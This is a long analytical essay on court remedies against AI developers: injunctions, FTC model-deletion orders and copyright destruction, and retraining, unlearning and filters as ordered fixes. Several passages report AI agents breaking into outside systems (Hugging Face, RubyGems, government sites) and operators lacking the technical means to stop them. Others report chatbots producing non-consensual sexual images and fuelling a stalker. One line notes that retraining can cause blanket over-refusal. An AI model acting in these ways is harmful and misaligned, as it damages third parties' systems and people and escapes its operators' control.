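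The publishers' remaining request was that Anthropic stop using their lyrics to train future models. They did not ask it to retrain or withdraw existing ones. Judge Eumi Lee denied the request in March 2025. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* recounts that the publishers had not said how many songs the order would cover, and their list kept growing. They also had not given Anthropic a definite way to identify their lyrics. The order would have covered portions of lyrics, so Anthropic might have had to look for passages such as a chorus quoted in a concert review.

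Lee also found no irreparable harm. The damage to the publishers' reputation seemed to come mostly from what Claude wrote, and the publishers had given up much of their best evidence of harm because they had already settled that issue. Lee was not persuaded that training had reduced the fees that lyric websites pay, and the publishers had not shown that money couldn't make up for such a loss.

Farella Braun + Martel conclude that the obstacle was unclear terms, not technical difficulty. This is correct but incomplete, because a fixed list of songs would have resolved the objection about vagueness but not the objection that a lost licence fee is a loss of money.

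In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had brought the case. The court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both through the chatbot's answers and by keeping the lyrics in its models. It also ordered the company to disclose information about its use of the lyrics and to pay damages. The judgment was not final when issued, because OpenAI could appeal to Munich's Higher Regional Court.

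The law explains part of the difference. A German court presumes that someone who has infringed a copyright may do it again, and it normally grants an injunction without asking whether money would be enough. GEMA also made a much narrower request. It named nine songs, which leaves little doubt about what OpenAI must not reproduce, while the request before Lee covered a catalogue that nobody had counted. The Munich ruling is less clear about what OpenAI must do to its models. A filter can stop ChatGPT from printing a lyric without changing the model's weights.

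### Grok and a stalker's account

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised pictures of large numbers of real women and children. California's attorney general sent xAI a letter in January demanding that it stop. Such a letter is not a court order, so a company that ignores it is not in contempt of court.

In March, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from generating sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of breach. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, had brought the case. xAI argued that it had tightened its safeguards and could not rule out all misuse. Offlimits had made such material shortly before the hearing, which undermined xAI's claim about its safeguards.

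The court prohibited a result and let xAI choose how to prevent it. Because the penalty is charged by the day, xAI owes the same for one bad image as for a thousand made on the same day. This eases the problem of rare failures, but it also gives xAI less reason to prevent more images that day after the first. An order against xAI doesn't remove images that people have already shared. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has since May 2026 given platforms 48 hours after a victim's request to remove intimate images posted without consent.

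American judges have been more willing to act when the request is small. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. OpenAI had already suspended his account. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order covered one account, required almost nothing of OpenAI and made clear what would breach it, but it could not stop the man from using another company's chatbot.

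At the other extreme, a woman in Hawaii asked a federal court in October 2025 to ban the use of AI throughout the state (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). Most requests fall between these extremes, including one from Florida that would affect everything OpenAI builds.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The suit makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The state wants an injunction, damages, disgorgement and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The defendants moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September. The judge found no federal jurisdiction over the state consumer protection claims, even though some of them rested on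 breaches of a federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against new models without independent guardrails and against ChatGPT's use by minors in Florida. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state also wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and from misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is. The state also objects to the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and to its prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

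Much of the motion's evidence concerns AI agents. It cites the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and access to an Australian government health portal. The motion also relies on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

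Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the state's lawyers calling OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". They add that only God's grace has kept one of its agents from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid. They thereby concede that the worst harm has not happened, and a judge who required likely harm, as federal courts do, might find it too speculative. The state can reply that a court that waits until a disaster is likely may be too late to prevent it, and that the break-ins, at least, have already happened.

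Uthmeier's lawyers also argue that OpenAI has in effect asked for the order, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." They cite an essay by the company and a letter from about 1,300 employees of AI firms, both of which supported enforced slowdowns if necessary.

In a brief public response reported by Walker and Lotz, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company was willing to work with Florida and other states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company can consistently want everyone to slow down and object to slowing down alone, because its competitors would continue and the public might be no safer. Florida could answer that a court can only deal with the defendant in front of it, and that a factory can't keep polluting a river just because other factories do.

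Shortly before the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Its lawyers could argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary. The state could respond that the pause shows the company can bear the hardship, and that only a court order would prevent it from resuming whenever it liked.

The motion's request for "third-party approved safety guardrails" is vaguer than most of its other requests. A workable order would have to name the third party and the standard it should apply. Florida has a rule much like Rule 65(d), so a judge could not simply order OpenAI to satisfy whichever expert the state later preferred. By contrast, anyone can check whether a chatbot calls itself "I", although it is less clear how many injuries a ban on the word would prevent.

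OpenAI may also be unable to obey an order to keep its agents out of other people's computers. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had classified, and reported that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In incidents involving information, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional power to stop the system, while in those involving agents they mostly lacked the technical means. If that is right, injunctions have more to offer in cases like Images than in cases like Agent, because a judge can supply legal authority but not a reliable way to control an agent. An order against developing new models would avoid this difficulty but have far greater drawbacks.

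A judge could grant one part of the motion and refuse another. Whether children should use ChatGPT has little to do with break-ins by agents or with whether OpenAI should train a larger model.

### People outside the lawsuit

Because users share one model, an order won by one person can change what all the others receive. The Supreme Court limited such effects in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), after several federal judges had issued nationwide injunctions against President Trump's order ending birthright citizenship for some children. It held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

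Complete relief for one person can still benefit others. The Court gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music at all hours. If one resident sues, the judge can order the neighbour to turn the music off, which also helps everyone else on the street. But a judge may not protect people outside the case simply because they have the same complaint.

Whether an AI case resembles the loud music example depends on the change the plaintiff needs. A developer can block one publisher's lyrics or one woman's face without altering anyone else's service, so a federal court should usually order no more than that. If only retraining would protect the plaintiff, everyone will get the retrained model. Developers will therefore argue that a narrow filter is enough, and plaintiffs will argue that users can easily get around it.

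The same dispute arose between Apple and Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite. In 2021, Epic won an injunction that required Apple to let app developers direct customers to cheaper ways to pay. Apple (2026) complained to the Supreme Court that the order gave "relief to millions of nonparty developers in a case brought by Epic alone". Epic argued that an order limited to itself would not repair the full harm, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed. The Supreme Court declined to take up this question (Daring Fireball, *Supreme Court Agrees to Review Apple's Petition Regarding Civil Contempt Finding*, 2026), so the wider order stands for now.

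Plaintiffs can avoid the limit by bringing a class action, or a state can sue for its residents. The limit also does not bind a state judge in Highlands County, because *CASA* concerned the powers of federal courts. Florida's motion raises a different problem of reach, since OpenAI trains its models for the whole world and does little of the training in Florida. A court with authority over a company can order it to act outside the state, but one county judge would then be setting policy for everyone who uses ChatGPT.

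An order to keep minors off ChatGPT looks easier to confine to Florida, provided OpenAI can tell who is a minor and where they are. If it can't, the order may also affect adults and people outside Florida. According to Perez, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

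### Free speech and Section 230

Developers have two further defences, one constitutional and one statutory. The First Amendment protects speech from the government, including from court injunctions. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

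Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Developers argue that people have a right to receive information regardless of who or what composes it, and that training a model to answer in a certain way is an editorial choice. Plaintiffs reply that nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words or meant anything by them. In Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies, the judge declined in May 2025 to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, and the parties settled before an appeals court could consider the point. The same dispute has arisen in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claims, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting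 Suit*.

Even if a chatbot's answers are speech, courts can forbid some kinds. The First Amendment does not protect copyright infringement, sexual images of real children or misleading advertising. In the United States, an order against reproducing nine songs would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. So would the order Florida wants, that OpenAI stop misdescribing its product, if the state can prove that the descriptions mislead. An order excluding every minor from ChatGPT would be much more likely to fail. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children in 2011. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check ages, but most of what a teenager reads on ChatGPT is more like a homework guide than pornography. An order limiting how the chatbot may discuss suicide with minors would restrict far less speech than excluding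 them.

The statutory defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It can block injunctions as well as damages. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's Supreme Court relied on it to release the review site Yelp from an order to remove a customer's defamatory reviews.

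The dispute over AI is about who provided the information. A developer can argue that a model recombines text written by others in response to a user's request. Its opponents say that the model writes new sentences, so the developer helped create them and Section 230 does not apply. The opponents seem to have the better argument in the Self-harm case, where no third party wrote the messages the teenager received. The Images case is somewhat closer, because a user supplies the photograph and asks for the result, but the model still draws the harmful part. Section 230 does not cover federal copyright claims, so it does not protect the developer in Books.

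### Obeying the letter of an order

An AI developer that loses on all these points may still follow the wording of an injunction while defeating its purpose. The 2021 order against Apple did not address commissions. When it took effect, Apple let app developers link to outside payment pages but charged a commission of 12% to 27% on the resulting purchases, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). Apple's usual rate was up to 30%, so an app developer that paid Apple 27% and a card processor about 3% would save nothing by using the link. Apple also restricted the placement and wording of the links.

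In April 2025 the trial judge found Apple in contempt for breaching both the text and the spirit of the order, and barred it from taking any commission on these purchases. In December the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but rejected the complete ban on commissions. It told the judge to impose either a penalty that Apple could end by complying or a better-tailored order.

In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) on one question. The Court will consider whether a company can be held in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that doesn't mention what the company did, or whether the injunction must clearly forbid that exact conduct.

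Apple argues that defendants don't get fair warning if a judge can decide afterwards what an order was really for, because they can't know in advance how to obey it. Trade associations supporting Apple add that this would make Rule 65's requirement that orders be specific pointless. AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026) reports that the federal government's top Supreme Court lawyer agreed with Apple about the legal standard but didn't take sides in the case.

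Epic denies that the Ninth Circuit relied only on the injunction's spirit. It says the commission breached the injunction's text because it had the effect of prohibiting links. In its November brief, quoted in Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*, Epic also argues that Apple's standard would produce "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole". Levytam (2026), in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, reports that Spotify and Microsoft have joined the states in wanting the Court to uphold the contempt ruling. The states have an interest in the outcome because they ask for many such orders themselves, including against OpenAI.

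The answer will matter even more for AI than for app stores, because a model can produce similar harmful content in so many ways that the wording of an order doesn't cover. Suppose a court orders a developer to stop its model from producing nude images of real people, and the model starts producing images of them in transparent swimwear. If Apple wins, the victims may have to return to court and wait months for a new order, only to find another variation. Judges would try to prevent this by writing longer and more technical injunctions, which might be out of date by the next release. If Epic wins, developers will have to guess how a judge would interpret the purpose of an order, and cautious ones will block harmless requests.

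German courts already take a middle position, in which an injunction covers the act the judge described and any other act with the same essential core. Under the Munich ruling, OpenAI could not have ChatGPT reproduce a song with one word changed in each line, but ChatGPT could still summarise what the song is about.

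## Orders to delete a model

An order to delete a model requires the developer to destroy it, usually because the developer trained it on data it had no right to use. An injunction like the Munich court's lets the developer keep the model. Lawyers also call deletion algorithmic disgorgement, on the theory that the model is a profit from misusing the data. The developer would keep that profit if it had to delete only the data.

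### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

In *The Deletion Remedy*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) traces model deletion to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica. This political consulting firm had deceptively collected the personal information of tens of millions of Facebook users and used it to train algorithms for targeting advertisements. The FTC ordered the firm to delete the information and any algorithms or other work that "originated, in whole or in part" from it. The firm had gone bankrupt the year before and did not contest the case, so the order had little effect on it.

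The next order was against Everalbum, a company that was still operating. It ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to train face recognition software. The FTC alleged that it had misled customers about this use and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The final order of May 2021 gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from its users. The company also had to confirm the destruction in writing, under penalty of perjury.

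Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order "an important course correction". When the FTC fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, he dissented, partly because Google kept an algorithm that the data had made more valuable.

In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using a biased facial recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as criminals. The settlement, which a court entered in February 2024, banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The company also had to delete the customer photos and videos it had used and any models derived from them "in whole or in part", and tell other firms that had received the images to do the same.

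The FTC used similar wording against Weight Watchers, the camera maker Ring and several other companies, although it excused Ring from any deletion that was "technically infeasible". The FTC did not always use the remedy when it could have. Amazon had unlawfully kept recordings of children talking to its Alexa assistant, but a 2023 order let it keep the models it had already trained on them. The order only barred Amazon from training on recordings once they were due for deletion.

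### A trace of unlawful data

Wilf-Townsend accepts that most of these orders were probably reasonable, because the companies had built specialised tools largely from the unlawful data. He objects to the wording, which could produce grossly disproportionate results if a court applied it to a general purpose model. His argument has four steps:

1. Disgorgement takes away the net profit attributable to a wrong, and tries not to punish beyond that.
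2. A claimant must therefore connect the profit to the wrong. A reasonable approximation is enough, but the link can't be too remote.
3. An order to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" from unlawful data requires neither proportion nor a causal link between the data and the model's value.
4. A trace of unlawful data can therefore destroy a whole model, even if the data added nothing to its value and caused no harm.

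He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and illustrates it with Shakespeare, whose complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of them. If training on the plays were unlawful, OpenAI would have to destroy GPT-4 under the FTC's usual wording, even though the model would presumably have been just as good at writing software or translating a contract without them.

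Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and 0.01% of its training data is unlawful. That data's pro rata share of the cost is $100,000. An order to delete the model would destroy an asset that cost 10,000 times as much.

A pro rata calculation is a crude measure, however. It divides up what the developer spent, most of which may have gone on computing, while disgorgement is based on what the developer gained. It also treats every token as equally valuable. If the unlawful 0.01% is hospital records, and the developer earns most of its money from a medical product that relies on them, $100,000 is far too low. If it is web pages that also appear elsewhere in the dataset, the developer may have gained nothing from those copies.

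Computer scientists have proposed better measures. One, the Shapley value from game theory, averages how much a dataset improves the model when added to each possible combination of the other datasets. Calculating it exactly for 20 datasets would mean training the model on about a million combinations (2^20). At $1 billion per model, anyone using the method would have to settle for a rough approximation.

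Wilf-Townsend thinks a rough estimate of how much the unlawful data contributed to a model's value will often be enough. A judge doesn't need a formula to see that one John Irving novel accounts for little of GPT-4's value, or that Cambridge Analytica's algorithms would have been worth little without the Facebook data. The hard cases lie in between, such as a lawfully trained general model that a developer fine-tunes on unlawful data. Margot Kaminski, reviewing his article on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, objects that arguments over valuation could undo one of the main benefits of deletion, which regulators like partly because they don't have to put a price on a loss of privacy.

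The threat of deletion also affects settlements. An author who has lost $5,000 has little bargaining power in an ordinary lawsuit. But if the court could order a $1 billion model deleted, the developer might pay far more than $5,000 to end the case, and the next author could then make the same threat.

### When deletion might still be fair

Wilf-Townsend proposes a test under which a judge would usually order deletion if the unlawful data supplied most of the model's value. In a private lawsuit, a useful model could still survive such an order, because the developer could pay the plaintiff not to enforce it. A regulator could hardly sell a developer permission to keep profiting from a violation, so Wilf-Townsend advises regulators to take extra care before ordering the deletion of a valuable model.

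If the data contributed only a small part of the model's value, the judge would consider how much the developer was at fault, the hardship on each side and the alternatives to deletion. A developer that ignored repeated warnings deserves less sympathy than one that bought a dataset in good faith from a supplier who lied about where it came from.

Wilf-Townsend compares the hardship of deleting a tainted model to that of removing a building that accidentally extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts prefer to order the removal of buildings that cross a boundary, but they usually let one like this stand, and make the owner pay, if removing it would be very expensive. The comparison works less well if the model keeps hurting the plaintiff, for example by revealing private facts about them that no filter can reliably block. Deletion could then be justified even if only a tiny share of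 the training data was tainted.

The judge would also consider people outside the case, including businesses that depend on the model and others whose data it may expose.

Alternatives to deletion include filters, further fine-tuning and unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Wilf-Townsend also suggests a compulsory licence, under which the developer pays a fee whenever the model produces something too close to a protected work. The developer would then have a financial reason to prevent copying, and the judge would not have to choose the technical method. But someone would have to decide which outputs are too close and count them. He concedes that a judge might sometimes prefer deletion simply because it is easier to administer.

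### Deterrence and the replacement of fines

Defenders of model deletion argue that the older remedies were too weak. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Goland, 2024) points out that companies that broke data collection laws used to face only deletion of the data and possibly a fine. A company could collect data illegally, train a model on it, delete the data and keep the product. Rebecca Slaughter, another former FTC commissioner, said the new orders should make clear to such companies that illegal collection was "Not worth it."

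A large enough fine could deter companies as well as a deletion order, but regulators would have to estimate how large, and they can set it too low, as Chopra argued in his dissent in the YouTube case. Damages also do little to stop a company that finds it profitable to keep using the model after paying them.

Severe penalties are also easier to justify if regulators rarely detect violations, just as damages may need multiplying when few victims claim. By this reasoning, destroying a $1 billion model over a $100,000 gain would be about right if regulators caught one violator in 10,000. Secret misuse of data may be common, but regulators would have to miss almost all of it to justify that ratio. Defenders of deletion orders can respond that the harm to the people in the data may be much greater than the developer's gain, which is often true of sensitive records and less often true of blog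 posts.

Kaminski also suggests that the FTC's commissioners may have turned to deletion partly to replace a power they lost in 2021. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not recover money for consumers under its main power to seek injunctions. The Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum cases, however, began before that ruling. Wilf-Townsend argues that the ruling need not affect deletion orders, because they involve no money and concern the future use of the model. No court had tested the FTC's power to order deletion when he wrote in 2025.

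### Destroying copies under copyright law

Under section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, a court can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the plates, moulds and "other articles by means of which such copies" can be reproduced. Congress was thinking of printing and recording equipment, but *The New York Times* has relied on the provision in its suit against OpenAI to seek the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporates its articles. By early 2024, four of 16 copyright complaints over generative AI had explicitly requested the destruction of models.

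To use this power on a model, a judge would have to decide that the model contains a copy of the work or is an article for making copies. The plaintiff's best evidence would be a long passage that the model reproduces almost word for word. European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the song lyrics. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, an English judge held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs used to train it.

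Even if the model qualifies, a court does not have to order its destruction, because the American statute provides only that it "may". Judges apply the same four requirements as for any permanent injunction, so the plaintiff must show, among other things, that money would not be enough and that destruction would not harm the public interest. A newspaper that sells licences to AI companies would have difficulty showing that money is not enough, because it has already put a price on the use of its articles.

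As of 2025, Wilf-Townsend had found no court ruling on model deletion under copyright or any other law. The Bartz settlement required Anthropic to destroy pirated files but not its models.

### Tainted data and harmful use

Christina Lee, whose work Kaminski reviews, argues that the FTC has been using one name for "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics." The older remedy deals with tainted data and rests on the principle that a wrongdoer should not profit, so it depends on how the developer got its training data. The newer one deals with harmful use and resembles a product recall, which regulators can order for a dangerous product even if its maker did nothing wrong.

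Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, treat Rite Aid as the turning point because the FTC accused the company of using face recognition unfairly, not of collecting data unlawfully. The order nevertheless kept the wording of the tainted data cases, which fits that complaint awkwardly. Software that a supplier had trained entirely on other people's faces could have misidentified Rite Aid's customers, yet an order to delete models derived from Rite Aid's images would not have covered it. The five-year ban dealt with the harm more directly, because it applied regardless of what the software had been trained on.

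Treating deletion as a recall also draws attention to milder orders. Regulators who find a fault in a car or a toaster can start with a warning or a repair, and stop sales or require refunds only if those fail. Deletion would be the last resort, and Lee would reserve it for egregious conduct or very serious potential harm.

Her main practical objection is that deletion often penalizes the wrong companies in the supply chain. If the firm that assembled a dataset broke the law, deleting the model punishes the developer that trained it on that data and everyone who built products on the model. If one deployer misused the model, deletion hurts every other deployer, while the guilty one can switch to a competitor's model.

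The objection that deleting a model harms the developer's customers is strongest for general purpose models, because many products use the same one. It is weaker when the developer broke the law, because almost any effective penalty on a supplier affects its customers. A judge could reduce the damage by giving customers several months to move to another model, but the plaintiff would then suffer the wrong for longer.

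### Deletion in the five cases

The books case is the most natural candidate for deleting a model, because the wrong lies in how the model was made. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate that 40 million books contain about 4.8 trillion tokens, or 120,000 each. At that rate, the 482,000 books in the Bartz class would contain about 58 billion tokens, or 0.4% of a 15-trillion-token dataset. If the model cost $1 billion, their pro rata share would be about $4 million. The authors could reasonably argue that edited books are worth more to a developer than the average web page, and that a company that knowingly used pirate libraries is highly culpable. But Judge Alsup ruled that the training itself was lawful, which makes it harder to call the model a profit from piracy. Payment also helps most authors more than deleting the model would.

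In the Self-harm case, there may be nothing wrong with the training data, so deletion would have to work as a recall. It would stop that model from encouraging anyone else to self-harm. But the developer could train a successor the same way, and the successor might behave just as badly unless the court also ordered changes to it.

The argument for deletion in the Images case depends on the model. A court has little reason to preserve a model built only to undress people in photographs, because nearly all its value comes from the harm. With a general image model, a judge would normally try filters first. The training data could change that. Suppose a few hundred of a model's billions of training pictures show the sexual abuse of real children. Their proportional share of the model's value would be almost nothing, but if the model could reproduce those children's faces, the continuing injury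 to them could outweigh the loss from deleting the model.

Deletion would be absurd in the Small error case, where the developer can correct the answer about the tax form and refund the users.

In the Agent case, if the developer could not keep the model from breaking into computers, taking it out of service would protect the public just as well as deleting it, and the developer could restore it after fixing the problem. Deletion would also destroy evidence. Investigators may want to find out why the agent behaved as it did, and other victims may need the model to prove their own claims.

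### Copies that survive

An order to delete an open-weight model can't reach most of the copies. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama. Other people have millions of copies of it, so even if Meta destroyed its own, a plaintiff whose private information was in the model would gain very little.

Wilf-Townsend is unsure whether the public release of a model's weights should count for or against deletion. Deletion is hard to justify if it doesn't protect the plaintiff, but a developer should not escape a penalty because it spread the harm more widely. Damages seem better suited to such a case. If courts refused to order the deletion of models whose weights were already public, a developer that expected to lose a lawsuit would have a reason to publish its model's weights.

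Verifying the deletion of a closed model is hard too. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector can watch engineers erase a file but can't establish that no other copy exists in a backup, in a cloud account or at an employee's home. A user who sees only a chatbot's answers usually can't tell which weights produced them.

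The developer can also preserve much of a model's value without keeping the file. Before the deadline, it could have the old model write millions of answers and train a new model on them. An order that covers anything derived "in whole or in part" from the original data would arguably include the new model, but only an inspector with access to the training records could find out how it was trained. If the order did cover every later model derived from the old one, it could require destroying years of work.

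Regulators therefore rely heavily on the developer's word, given in sworn statements such as Everalbum's. These statements have some force, because an executive who lies in one risks prosecution and former employees may report the lie.

In a recent example, the face recognition company Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7, 2026 that it had deleted about three million OkCupid user photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai had received the photos from the dating site in 2014 without the users' knowledge. Deletion doesn't undo any benefit Clarifai gained from the photos in the 12 years before the certification.

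### The FTC's retreat

The FTC brought its case against OkCupid and the site's affiliate Match Group Americas, and had not accused Clarifai of anything. OkCupid and Match settled in March 2026 without paying a penalty. The order forbids them to misrepresent how they collect and disclose personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026).

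On the day the FTC announced the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained open but that a remedy had to "actually solve the problem", as Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reported. Deletion could still meet that test in a case like Cambridge Analytica's, where the algorithms were the main product of the deception.

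The FTC has also begun to undo old orders. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside a 2024 order in which earlier commissioners had barred Rytr, an AI writing company, from offering a service that writes customer reviews, because users might post fake ones. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the FTC now found no violation in the original complaint. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive reviews itself or had reason to know that its users would break the law.

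The Rytr order did not involve deleting a model, so its reversal does not directly affect that remedy. But it makes the FTC less likely to pursue a developer over what users might do with a general purpose model, and a remedy requires a violation. Rite Aid's case was different because the FTC alleged that the company's system had already led staff to accuse innocent customers.

State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can ask a court to order deletion without the FTC's permission. Texas sought deletion when it sued Meta over biometric data, a case Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion. As the FTC steps back, these requests are more likely to come from plaintiffs who have no duty to consider what the public would lose.

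## Retraining, unlearning and filters as things a court can order

A court that finds deletion too harsh can let a developer stay in business on condition that it changes the model or the software around it. The changes range from training a new model to checking users' ages.

A judge choosing between retraining, unlearning and filters has to know whether the aim is to remove data or to suppress answers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that people often use "unlearning" for both. After removal, the unwanted data has no influence on the model's weights. Suppression makes a certain kind of answer less likely to reach users, whatever the weights contain.

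Suppressing a model's outputs does not remove what it learned. If a filter blocks pictures of Spider-Man, the weights still reflect the pictures the model trained on. Removing pictures from the training data can also fail to stop a model from drawing the character they show. The image model CommonCanvas trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw a recognisable Mickey because the licensed pictures included people's own photographs of the character. The Books case therefore calls for removal if the court holds that the training was wrongful, while the Images case calls mainly for suppression.

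### Training a new model without the data

Engineers cannot find and erase a single book in a model's weights, so the only sure way to remove one is to take it out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this retraining the gold standard of unlearning.

Retraining a model is expensive, but less so than developing it was. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) puts the cost of the most expensive training run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Developers spend far more on the experiments that come before the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research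 and development computing in 2024. A developer that has to retrain already knows which methods work, so it can skip most of those experiments.

The largest developers could afford to repeat a final training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a $500 million run would equal less than five days of that spending. A smaller company would find it harder. Final runs took 22.6% of the research computing budget at the Chinese developer MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, so repeating them would take more than twice the share of MiniMax's budget.

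The time retraining takes may matter more than the money. A leading model's training run usually takes months, and the developer must then repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests. Runs have also been getting longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018, according to Epoch AI. A judge would have to decide whether the old model could stay in service in the meantime. Retraining would also burden the public with carbon emissions. Training xAI's Grok 4 produced an estimated 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

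The new model would also behave differently from the old one in ways unrelated to the removed data. Training involves chance, for example in the order the program reads the files, so two models trained on the same dataset can give noticeably different answers to the same question. Every deployer would therefore have to test its product again.

Engineers have designed a cheaper form of retraining. They divide the data into portions and train a separate part of the system on each, so that to remove a file they retrain only the part that used it. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer must build a model this way from the start. A court could require the method for future models, but it would not help with an existing one.

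The best evidence that leaving data out works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

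The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much effort as models given safeguards after training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt, and no model withstood every attack.

The experiment supports ordering a developer to filter its next training run, though the models were tiny by the standards of 2026. It also shows how much harmless material a crude filter can remove. In a later training stage, the word list alone would have excluded 9.4% of documents. A second program that judged the content of the flagged documents reduced the share to 5%.

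An outsider can check that a model was retrained without a particular work only by inspecting the training files and records. The model's answers are poor evidence, because a model trained on reviews of a novel can describe the plot without having been trained on the novel.

### Further training

In the Self-harm case, a court would more naturally order further training of the existing model, based on ratings of its answers to thousands of difficult messages. This usually takes much less time and computing than training a model from the start, but it is not always cheap. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI chose to put more computing into this later stage for GPT-5 because that stage brought larger improvements for the money.

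Further training changes how a model usually behaves, but often without removing its ability to behave as it did before. It can also cause unintended changes. A chatbot trained to avoid one dangerous reply about suicide might start refusing to discuss the subject at all. An expert could check for both problems by sending the same messages to the old and new versions, provided the developer had not seen the messages in advance.

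### Unlearning

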